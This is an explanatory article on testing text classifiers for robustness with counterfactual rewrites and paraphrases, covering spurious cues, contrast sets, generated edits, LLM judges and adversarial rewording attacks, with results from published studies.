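# Testing text classifiers with counterfactual rewrites and paraphrases, and measuring robustness by hidden-state similarity

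## Two kinds of rewrite and what a robust classifier should do with each

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. In sentiment analysis the labels are usually "positive" and "negative". In content moderation they might be "allowed" and "toxic". In natural language inference the input is a pair of sentences, and the label states whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some classifiers are encoders such as BERT, a neural network from Google that developers fine-tune (train further) on labelled examples. Others are large language models that receive the text and an instruction to answer with a label.

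Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test texts that it did not meet in training. That figure leaves open what the classifier would do with the same texts in other words, or with one important word changed. To find out, a tester rewrites the test texts. Take a one-line film review and two rewrites of it:

- Original: "I enjoyed every minute of this horror film." The correct label is positive.
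- Paraphrase: "This scary movie kept me entertained from start to finish." The correct label is still positive.
- Counterfactual rewrite: "I hated every minute of this horror film." The correct label is now negative.

The paraphrase shares only the word "this" with the original but expresses the same opinion. The counterfactual rewrite keeps seven of the original's eight words but reverses the opinion. An original and one rewrite of each kind form a triplet, and this one is the running example below.

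Write *f*(x) for the label that a classifier *f* gives to a text x, and O(x) for the correct label, meaning the one on which careful human readers would agree. A paraphrase p has O(p) = O(x), and the classifier should satisfy

*f*(p) = *f*(x).

A counterfactual rewrite c has O(c) ≠ O(x), and the classifier should satisfy

*f*(c) = O(c).

The paraphrase condition only compares the classifier's outputs on x and p, so a classifier that mislabels x can meet it by giving p the same wrong label. The counterfactual condition has to specify the correct label, because requiring only a change of answer is too weak. In an example from *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), the premise is that some students are inside a lecture hall, and an editor changed the second sentence from "Students are indoors" (entailment) to "Students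 are on the soccer field" (contradiction). A classifier that moves from "entailment" to "neutral" would meet the weaker requirement but still be wrong.

### Why the paraphrase condition is not enough

A classifier that answers "positive" to every text passes every paraphrase test. Its flip rate (the share of original-paraphrase pairs whose predicted labels differ) is 0%, the best possible score. But an original and its counterfactual rewrite have different correct labels, so a constant answer is never right about both, and the classifier's pair accuracy (the share of original-counterfactual pairs with both labels right) is also 0%. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative originals, it still labels half of the counterfactual rewrites correctly, but only those whose originals it got wrong.

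Such classifiers occur in practice. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, fine-tuned a small encoder called Electra to decide whether two sentences mean the same, and it labelled every pair "equivalent". When they swapped the order of the sentences, its answers agreed with its earlier ones 100% of the time, against 91.9% for human annotators. Its accuracy was 68.4%, the share of equivalent pairs in the data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, used a similar classifier as a baseline. The task was to fill a blank in differently worded statements of one fact, and the baseline always gave the most common answer. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, while the most consistent real model, a large BERT, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate.

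Among prompted language models, the relationship between consistency and accuracy depends on model size. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models multiple-choice questions in the original wording and in five paraphrases. In models of up to 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of −0.51, so the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. In larger models the correlation was +0.79. Six models at the bottom of the ranking had nearly identical scores on each benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as would be expected if each model always picked the same option number. Stable answers are therefore a good sign mainly in strong models.

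### Two opposite failures

A classifier fails the paraphrase condition if its answer changes when the correct label doesn't, and it fails the counterfactual condition if its answer stays the same after an edit that changes the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls these failures excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Suppose the classifier *f* gives an input x its correct label, O(x). An example of excessive sensitivity is a nearby input x\* with *f*(x\*) ≠ *f*(x), on the assumption that so small a change leaves the correct label the same. An example of excessive invariance is a nearby x\* with *f*(x\*) = *f*(x) although O(x\*) ≠ O(x). In the running example, the classifier would be excessively sensitive if it answered "negative" to the review of the scary movie that kept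 the reviewer entertained, and excessively invariant if it answered "positive" to "I hated every minute".

Tramèr and colleagues worked with images. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) applied the pair of definitions to text, calling them "fickle" and "obstinate"; other authors use "over-sensitive" and "over-stable". A fine-tuned BERT in that study made both errors on a single item from a duplicate-question task. It correctly labelled two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When "digital" was replaced with "digitized" in one of them, the model changed its answer to "non-duplicate", with 92.3% confidence. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness", it still answered "duplicate", and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

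The same combination appears outside classification. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited programming problems and ran the code that six leading models of mid-2025 wrote in response. When they deleted 90% of a problem's words, the models still produced the standard solution in 85% of cases. When they swapped one pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs changed accordingly. Testing only with deletions would therefore have made these models look very robust. The models relied partly on a descriptive function name left in the prompt, and masking it cut the rate of standard solutions by 10 to 21 percentage points. Newer models have replaced all six, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measure of current systems.

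### Spurious cues

Both failures often occur because the classifier has learned to rely on the wrong part of the text. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on which label is correct. Kaushik and colleagues describe this in terms of intervention, where changing the feature doesn't change the correct label. Their main example is genre. When they trained a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, on IMDb film reviews, "horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" was among the signs of a positive one. Such a classifier would lean towards a negative label on the running example because of the film's genre.

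Reviews contain enough of these cues to support a weak classifier on their own. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite reviews so that the opposite label applied, then removed from the training texts every passage that the workers had edited. Three simple classifiers trained on the remainder still got 58% to 60% of ordinary reviews right, where guessing gives 50%. (BERT, trained on the same remainder, got 49%.)

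*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways that genre can come to predict opinion. The first is confounding, where a common cause affects both. For example, fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than horror fans do. The second is selection. If a dataset only includes films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then horror will predict *high* scores in that dataset. The direction of the correlation therefore depends on how the data was collected, and it can reverse when the classifier is used elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues add that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the application, since using genre to predict opinion may be reasonable for some purposes.

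A correlation in the data does not prove that a given model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this for natural language inference by having a language model edit texts to remove a suspected cue while keeping the correct label, then measuring whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue fell. Of ten cues with a strong statistical link to a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same family, on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model used it. For sentiment, *UNMASK* found no reliance on any of the 13 features it could test. However, those features were largely sentiment words, and the test covered only one BERT model per dataset, so the result does not rule out reliance on genre words.

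### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The literature uses one word for three sorts of edit, and they call for different behaviour from the classifier.

Kaushik and colleagues define a counterfactual as a text edited so that a different label becomes correct, with no unnecessary changes. For example, if an edit changes "enjoyed" to "hated", the classifier's prediction should change from positive to negative.

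Veitch and colleagues use "counterfactual" for a change to an attribute that should not affect the label. They write X(z) for the text that would have existed had the attribute Z taken the value z, with all else fixed, and call a classifier *f* counterfactually invariant to Z if *f*(X(z)) = *f*(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Their example replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, in a film review. In the running example, "horror" would become "romantic". The two sentences describe different films, so they are not synonymous, but the classifier should keep its label, as it would for a paraphrase.

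A third use comes from research on explaining decisions. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, define a counterfactual as the smallest edit that changes the model's own prediction to a chosen label, which means minimising the distance between x and c subject to *f*(c) = y′. This definition does not depend on the correct label. If a classifier wrongly labels the horror review negative, and replacing "horror" with "romantic" changes the prediction to positive, that swap is a counterfactual explanation, and it is useful because it exposes the cue. But "I hated every minute" does not qualify if the classifier ignores the edit, which is the case a robustness test is meant to find. The survey itself mixes the two kinds by including Kaushik and colleagues' human edits under this definition. Confusing them can harm training. According to *Explaining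 NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), which presents a method for finding such explanatory edits, naively adding them to the training data could reinforce the artifacts they expose.

From here on, "counterfactual" without a qualifier means an edit that changes the correct label.

### From text to label

A neural classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers recomputes these vectors in sequence. In most current models, each token's vector takes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "film" can reflect that somebody enjoyed it. The vectors at each layer are called hidden states. Pooling turns the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, for instance by averaging them or by taking only the last. The classification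 head, usually a layer or two, converts that vector into a score for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

One of Kaushik and colleagues' classifiers is a small network that represents each token with 50 numbers and reads the sequence in both directions with a single recurrent layer. Pooling then keeps the largest value in each dimension across all tokens, and the head consists of a 50-unit layer and an output layer that yields probabilities. With a large pretrained encoder, the usual method is to add a new head and fine-tune all the weights, as Jang and colleagues did for nearly all their models. A prompted language model needs no new head. Lunardi and colleagues numbered the options and took the most probable next token as the answer, so the layer that normally scores the whole vocabulary served as the head.

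The two conditions above concern only the classifier's final output. A paraphrase's hidden states may lie far from the original's even when the head gives both texts the same label, and Tramèr and colleagues note that invariance in a model's final classifications implies nothing about its earlier layers. Comparing the hidden states requires a separate measurement, most often cosine similarity.

### A definition borrowed from images

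Much early work on robust text classifiers took its definition of robustness from image recognition, where a classifier is robust at x if it gives the same label to every input within some small distance ε of x. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that this definition fits language badly.

Words are discrete but embedding space is continuous, so almost every point in a ball around the embedding of "good" corresponds to no word. A classifier may therefore fail the test because of a point that no writer could produce.

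Counting only the points that correspond to real words fixes this, but the test then covers only replacing or deleting individual words. A classifier that handles "the movie was good" correctly under all such changes will also handle "the film was nice", but it may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller".

The most serious objection is that replacing a word with a nearby one may not preserve the label. Embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do. A ball around "good" that is large enough for a meaningful test may therefore contain "bad". If robustness means giving the same prediction throughout the ball, a robust classifier must then give the same label when "bad" replaces "good", even if that word determines the correct label.

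Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that this last problem exists for images. A distance suits the task only if, for every input x, all inputs with the same correct label as x lie closer to x than all inputs with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Counting changed words fails this criterion, because in the running example the counterfactual is one word away and the paraphrase is almost a complete rewrite. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) makes the same point with an example in which changing one word turns a request to describe the "hunting" behaviour of domestic cats into one about their "sleeping" behaviour.

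Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit recogniser that was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of them edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and the model agreed with human readers on 12% of the results. The proof was sound, but it assumed that changes within the limit would not alter the correct label.

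Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in text. They trained BERT on inference data in which they had replaced randomly chosen words with close neighbours in embedding space. This cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. Some antonym swaps leave the correct label unchanged, so the absolute rates are probably too high, but that does not obviously explain why they rose.

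La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's own experiments used much smaller networks, with about 40,000 parameters. With ordinary training, these networks scored about 90% on a standard sentiment test and 40% to 48% on template sentences with a negation. Training for robustness in the ε-ball sense mostly did not help. It cut one type of network's accuracy on reviews of mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%. The only statistically significant gain was on negation, where another type of network improved from 38% to 50%, which is chance level.

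La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose linguistic rules in place of the ball. A rule generates variants of a text, such as negations of it, and a classifier is robust to the rule if its average performance on the variants is at most a small amount τ below its general performance on the task. A rule may preserve or reverse the correct label, so the definition covers both paraphrases and counterfactual rewrites. It also takes more work to apply, because someone has to write the rule or the rewrite and then check which label is correct.

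## Building a counterfactual test set

In the running example, changing one word turns a positive review into a negative one. Real reviews can be hundreds of words long and often mix praise with complaint. A tester who wants several hundred counterfactual rewrites therefore needs editing rules and a way to check that each edit changed the review's true label.

### The procedure

1. Choose the originals. Draw them at random from texts that the classifier did not meet in training, with equal numbers for each label. The number of pairs sets the precision of the result: if a classifier gets both texts right in 78% of 488 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and with 70 pairs it is about 10.
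2. Decide which edits to allow. List the features that determine the label in this task (for reviews, perhaps negation, strength of praise and star ratings) and aim the edits at them. If the input is a pair of sentences, decide which one the editor may change. Record the type of each edit, so that the results can later show which types cause errors.
3. Make the smallest edit that changes the correct label. The text must stay coherent, and every passage that bears on the label has to change. A review with "I hated every minute" at the start and "ten out of ten" at the end has no clear label. Editors should not see the classifier's predictions while they write.
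4. Relabel blind. Someone other than the editor labels each rewrite without seeing the original or the intended label. Mixing in unedited texts helps to hide which ones are rewrites.
5. Discard ambiguous cases. Remove a pair if the labellers disagree about the rewrite or think that the original label still applies, and report how many pairs this removed.

### Rewritten film reviews and sentence pairs

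Kaushik and colleagues followed a similar procedure in 2019 with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They left out the longest 20% of IMDb reviews to keep the editing manageable, then sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They asked two workers to rewrite each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. That left 60 reviews with no acceptable rewrite. For each of the others, they picked one rewrite at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

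The workers found many ways to reverse an opinion. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, and a third raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers given the same review mostly edited different places. On average, both edited 25.5% of the positions that either edited, and this overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. So a long text has many possible small counterfactual edits, and a test set usually contains only one of them.

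For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset. Workers rewrote the first sentence (the premise) and, separately, the second (the hypothesis), once for each of the two other labels, giving four rewrites per pair. Three different workers then checked each rewrite, and the researchers settled disagreements. This process removed about 9% of the data. The checkers saw the intended label and judged whether it fitted, which is a weaker test than blind labelling. The whole collection cost $10,778, at $0.65 per rewrite and $0.15 per check. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to rewrite a review and about four to rewrite a sentence.

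Kaushik and colleagues then trained several sentiment classifiers on the original reviews, on the rewrites, or on both. The table shows accuracy on the 488 test reviews and on their rewrites for a linear support vector machine, the small recurrent network described earlier, and BERT.

| Training texts | Linear: originals | Linear: rewrites | Recurrent: originals | Recurrent: rewrites | BERT: originals | BERT: rewrites |
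|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 rewrites | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| About 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| About 19,000 originals and 1,707 rewrites | 87.8% | 76.2% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

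The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on rewrites, and the one trained on rewrites did little better than guessing on originals. Training on both recovered most of the lost accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 1.4 points higher on originals than the one trained on both, but 33 points lower on rewrites. A cue such as "horror" appears in a review and in its rewrite with opposite labels, so a classifier trained on both can't use it to predict the label. When trained on only one set, BERT lost less accuracy on the other, perhaps because its pretraining had exposed it to far more text.

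Some of the gain may come from learning how these workers edit, since they produced both the training and test rewrites. BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But the mixture also helped on unedited texts, where BERT trained on it beat BERT trained on the same number of originals by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 4.1 on Yelp reviews and 3.6 on tweets.

In the inference task, BERT trained on about 1,700 originals scored 72.2% on originals, 59.5% on pairs with a rewritten hypothesis and 39.7% on pairs with a rewritten premise, where guessing gives about a third. Adding the rewrites to the training data, for a total of 8,300 pairs, changed these scores to 73.5%, 69.6% and 64.6%. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, 60 times as many, gave 90.4%, 74.3% and 54.3%, which is a larger gap between originals and rewritten premises. Premise edits are hard because a model can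 often predict the label from SNLI's hypotheses alone. A recurrent network that read only the hypothesis got 69.0% of ordinary pairs right. A premise edit changes the correct label but not the hypothesis, so this network repeated its old answer and scored 15.4%. In a later test, however, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that training on the SNLI rewrites generalised no better than training on ordinary examples.

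### Contrast sets written by experts

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, gave the editing to specialists, in most cases the people who had built the dataset. They did this for ten datasets. A contrast set is a group of texts close to one original x. Formally it is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where d is a distance, y′ is the correct label of x′, and y′ usually differs from the label of x. This is the ball from image recognition again, but the correct label may change inside it, so the trouble with "good" and "bad" does not arise. Gardner and colleagues did not try to define d for text and relied on the experts' judgement of what counts as a small change.

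The main score for contrast sets is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every text right, including the original. If each set holds one original and one counterfactual rewrite, consistency equals pair accuracy. Some sets also include edits that keep the label. For instance, in a dataset about the order of events, swapping the order in which a sentence mentions two events can leave the answer unchanged.

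| Task | Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes/no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Order of two events | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Whether a sentence fits two photographs | LXMERT | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

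To check whether the edited items were harder or badly labelled, Gardner and colleagues answered items from four datasets themselves, with nobody answering an item they had written. They scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on rewritten ones, and 91.5% and 90.3% on arguments. Their score fell further, from 95.2% to 88.4%, on a reading task about who a pronoun refers to, so harder questions probably explain part of the models' decline on that task.

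The experts edited the same 488 test reviews as Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers, and both studies used the same BERT set-up. In the crowd workers' study, BERT's accuracy was 93.2% on the original reviews and 88.3% on the edited ones. The BERT model in the table scored 84.2% on the experts' edits. The experts' edits therefore seem somewhat harder to classify, though the two models were trained separately.

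Gardner and colleagues recommend editing without looking at a model's answers, because an editor who sees them starts tailoring the edits to that model's quirks. They accept trying a model on a few early edits to see which features are worth editing. They also warn that contrast sets can only reveal failures, because a model that passes may still fail on a similar text outside the set.

For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. Reviews took longer, at roughly seven minutes each. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking 588 of them.

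### Trained generators and prompted models

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write these edits, because moving a text across a label boundary "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) nevertheless built a generator in *Polyjuice* by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to make requested types of edits, such as negating, inserting, deleting, changing a quantity and restructuring. Once trained, such a generator can produce thousands of edits with no further human writing. However, it needs existing counterfactual pairs to learn from, and *TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a rival method, points out that many classification tasks have none.

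A prompted language model needs no such pairs. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, introduced a method called FIZLE. Its simplest version asks a language model to edit a text minimally so that a different label applies, without showing it any examples. The method is cheap but unreliable. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, compared it with their own method, iFlip, which adds a loop:

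1. A language model writes a first rewrite for a chosen target label.
2. A separate classifier, here BERT, labels the rewrite. If it gives the target label, the process stops.
3. Otherwise the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced it, or the language model's own written criticism of the rewrite.

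The next table compares the two methods, with Llama-3.3-70B as the writer and written criticism as iFlip's feedback. The flip columns give the share of rewrites that changed BERT's label. Similarity is the cosine similarity between a small encoder's vectors for the original and the rewrite, and a value near 1 suggests a small edit.

| Text edited | FIZLE: flips | FIZLE: similarity | iFlip: flips | iFlip: similarity |
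|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb review | 92.4% | 0.87 | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| News article (four topics) | 41.6% | 0.71 | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| SNLI premise | 40.2% | 0.90 | 56.6% | 0.82 |
| SNLI hypothesis | 53.4% | 0.93 | 68.0% | 0.86 |

On reviews, the loop flipped more labels without reducing similarity. Elsewhere, the extra flips required larger edits, especially for news, where changing the topic can mean replacing most of the content. Edits can also be too small to change the label. With Qwen3-32B as the writer instead, FIZLE's news rewrites had a similarity of 0.86 to the originals, but only 16.4% changed BERT's label. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that the simpler methods often replaced only some of the mentions of a person or organisation.

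A prompted model can therefore replace most of the human writing for reviews, but human editors still look safer for inference, at least compared with the three open models in this study.

### Why generated edits need independent labels

As with the counterfactual explanations described earlier, a flip in BERT's answer doesn't mean that the correct label has changed. The flip rates above don't measure the share of correct labels, so they can't be compared with the 93.9% that people scored on the experts' reviews.

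The loop also makes the rewrites unsuitable for testing the same classifier. If a tester keeps only the rewrites to which BERT gave the target label, BERT's accuracy on them will be 100%, because the loop has removed every rewrite that BERT got wrong. This matters less for explaining a classifier's decisions and supplying training data, the purposes for which iFlip was designed. For testing, the classifier should not be used to select or label the rewrites.

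Polyjuice's commands specify a kind of edit but not a label, so someone has to work out the correct label afterwards. The original label may no longer hold, as when "This movie is great" becomes "This movie is supposed to be great", an example from *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Some outputs have no good label at all. One pair in that paper's sentiment data is "A dog is embraced by the dog", labelled positive, and the same sentence with "not", labelled negative. Few readers would find an opinion about a film in either sentence, and the fifth step of the procedure would remove both.

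Balashankar and colleagues wanted to label large numbers of Polyjuice edits for training without paying people to read them all. They trained a second classifier, *h*, whose input is the original x, its known label y and the rewrite c, and whose output is the rewrite's label:

y′ = *h*(x, c, y).

People labelled a small share of the rewrites, and *h* was trained on those. Its task is easier than labelling c from scratch, because it only has to learn which differences reverse a label. For example, it can learn that adding "supposed to be" often turns praise into disappointment. A second version also receives the original classifier *f*'s predictions for both texts, so the formula becomes y′ = *h*(x, c, y, *f*(x), *f*(c)). This version can learn where *f* tends to be wrong, for instance when *f* predicts "positive" because the text contains the word "amazing".

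Which rewrites people label also matters. Balashankar and colleagues picked the ones the model was most uncertain about, since it learns the most from them. With human labels for 10% of the rewrites, the method improved accuracy on counterfactual tests by 18% to 20% and cut errors on six datasets from other sources by 14% to 21%. Labelling all the rewrites by hand gave similar gains.

Training can still work with some wrong labels, but in a test set each wrong label marks a classifier's correct answer as an error. A pairwise labeller is therefore most useful in building a test set for setting aside edits that probably failed, so that people can label the rest blind.

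### How models do on these tests

By 2023, fine-tuned models had nearly closed the gap for film reviews. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families, with up to 13 billion parameters. The best result was 94.5% on Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten reviews and 95.7% on the experts' rewrites. The gaps were larger on other tasks. The best accuracy on the SNLI rewrites was 82.9%, about 9 points below the same model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, and the best on the BoolQ contrast set was 79.3%, about 10 points below.

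Gupta and colleagues also tested three prompted models, Flan-T5-11B, Tülu-2-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat, on contrast sets, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Flan-T5 was much more consistent than the 2020 models on four of the datasets, but its consistency was still low on everything except film reviews. Having it reason step by step before answering did not raise its consistency on any dataset. Tülu-2 and Llama-2 were newer but less consistent on average.

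More recent evidence comes from language models that act as judges, which are classifiers in the sense used here: the input is an answer and a criterion, and the label is "satisfied" or "violated". Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and chose one criterion for each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then assessed each answer separately. In 493 usable pairs its verdicts were:

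| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both as intended | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both the wrong way round | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" for both | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" for both | 112 | 22.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right. The verdicts that got 37.7% of pairs right were correct on about 60% of individual answers, so scoring by answer makes the same behaviour sound less alarming.

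Some of these failures may not be the judge's. Mistral-7B may have written answers that missed their target, and the researchers inspected the pairs but report no independent labels. They also ran the models with some randomness in their output, which could explain some of the reversed verdicts.

In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The same judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma-7B and 32.2% for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Most often it answered "violated" both times, which can be correct if the new criterion is not an exact negation of the old one. For example, an answer that names no drug violates both "recommends the right dose" and "recommends a wrong dose".

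The judge is a small model from 2024, and larger models are much better at making counterfactual edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled a film review or sentence pair, tried to reverse its own label with a minimal edit, and then labelled the result. The share of edits that succeeded rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Size had a correlation of 0.87 with success but only 0.32 with how much of the original wording survived, so the larger models did not succeed by rewriting more. They were better at finding the words that mattered, and their edits fell more often on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

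## Building a paraphrase test set and checking that meaning is kept

A paraphrase may change every word of a text, as long as the correct label stays the same. Suppose a rewriter turns "I enjoyed every minute of this horror film" into "This scary movie was just about watchable". A classifier that changes its answer to "negative" may well be right, but a tester who hasn't noticed the shift in meaning will count that answer as a failure.

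Good classifiers seldom change their labels on valid paraphrases, so even a few paraphrases that change the correct label can greatly inflate the measured flip rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 paraphrases have changed the correct label, and the classifier gives all 50 the new label. If it also wrongly changes its label on 3% of the other 950, or about 29 texts, the measured flip rate is 7.9% instead of 3%, and nearly two-thirds of the flips are correct answers.

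What a paraphrase has to preserve depends on the task. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change to a question as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. Preserving the dictionary meaning is not always enough. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. In content moderation, a paraphrase that changes only the tone can also change the correct label.

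### Four ways to reword a text

| Method | What it varies | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Single words, within a fixed sentence structure | Picks the wrong sense of a word, or a word that fits the sentence but means something else |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Wording, idiom and some word order | Loses nuance, especially through a distant language |
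| Human rewriting | Anything | Costs more, and hurried writers change little |
| Language-model rewriting | Anything, depending on the prompt | Softens, standardises or pads the text |

Programs for synonym substitution differ mainly in where they find the new word. Some use WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonyms. Others take the nearest neighbours in an embedding space, or use a model such as BERT to fill the gap left by the original word. Embedding neighbours can change the meaning of a sentence. In an example from Morris and colleagues, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

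One-way translation provides some indirect evidence about back-translation. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2022) found that translating Spanish tweets into English largely preserved their sentiment, but that translation did not preserve writers' apparent gender. The paper's classifiers attributed 53% to 56% of a set of Italian reviews to men, but 64% of the English translations. Back-translation may therefore suit a sentiment test better than a test that depends on a writer's style.

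People can restructure a whole text while checking that its meaning stays the same. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial GLUE* that paid writers tend to minimize effort and take shortcuts, which narrows the range of rewordings.

Most testers now use a language model to write paraphrases. In their benchmark study, Lunardi and colleagues asked a model for five paraphrases of each question at once. They told it to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions. They left the answer options in their original order and excluded the few cases that failed their checks.

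Language-model paraphrases can also be too easy. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase multiple-choice questions, then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from typos and other word-level noise. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 percentage points to any type of paraphrase, but 6.5 points to the worst word-level noise. The six open models lost 1.2 points or less to paraphrases, while GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. The models with small losses may cope well with rewording, but Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may also have put the questions into more standard language, which is easier for other models to process.

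### Ordinary rewording and the search for a breaking point

When a tester writes the paraphrases before running the classifier on them, the flip rate estimates how often the label would change if someone had happened to word the text differently.

An adversarial attack tries one rewording after another until the classifier's label changes. Morris and colleagues describe the attack as a search for a text x′ that achieves a goal, such as changing the label (*f*(x′) ≠ *f*(x)), while satisfying constraints on meaning, grammar, the amount of change and how suspicious the text looks. TextFooler, a widely used attack, ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction and replaces the important ones with near neighbours in an embedding space. Its success rate is the share of texts for which it finds a wording that changes the label.

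The attack is the right test if people will try to get past the classifier, as with a spam or toxicity filter. Its success rate is a poor measure of how the classifier handles text from ordinary users, who don't query the model to choose their words.

Success rates also depend heavily on the constraints. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search and a slower genetic search on the same BERT model under the same constraints. TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of film-review sentences under loose constraints and 10.6% under strict ones. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and 12.0%, despite making over 100 times as many queries to the model as TextFooler's search under the strict constraints.

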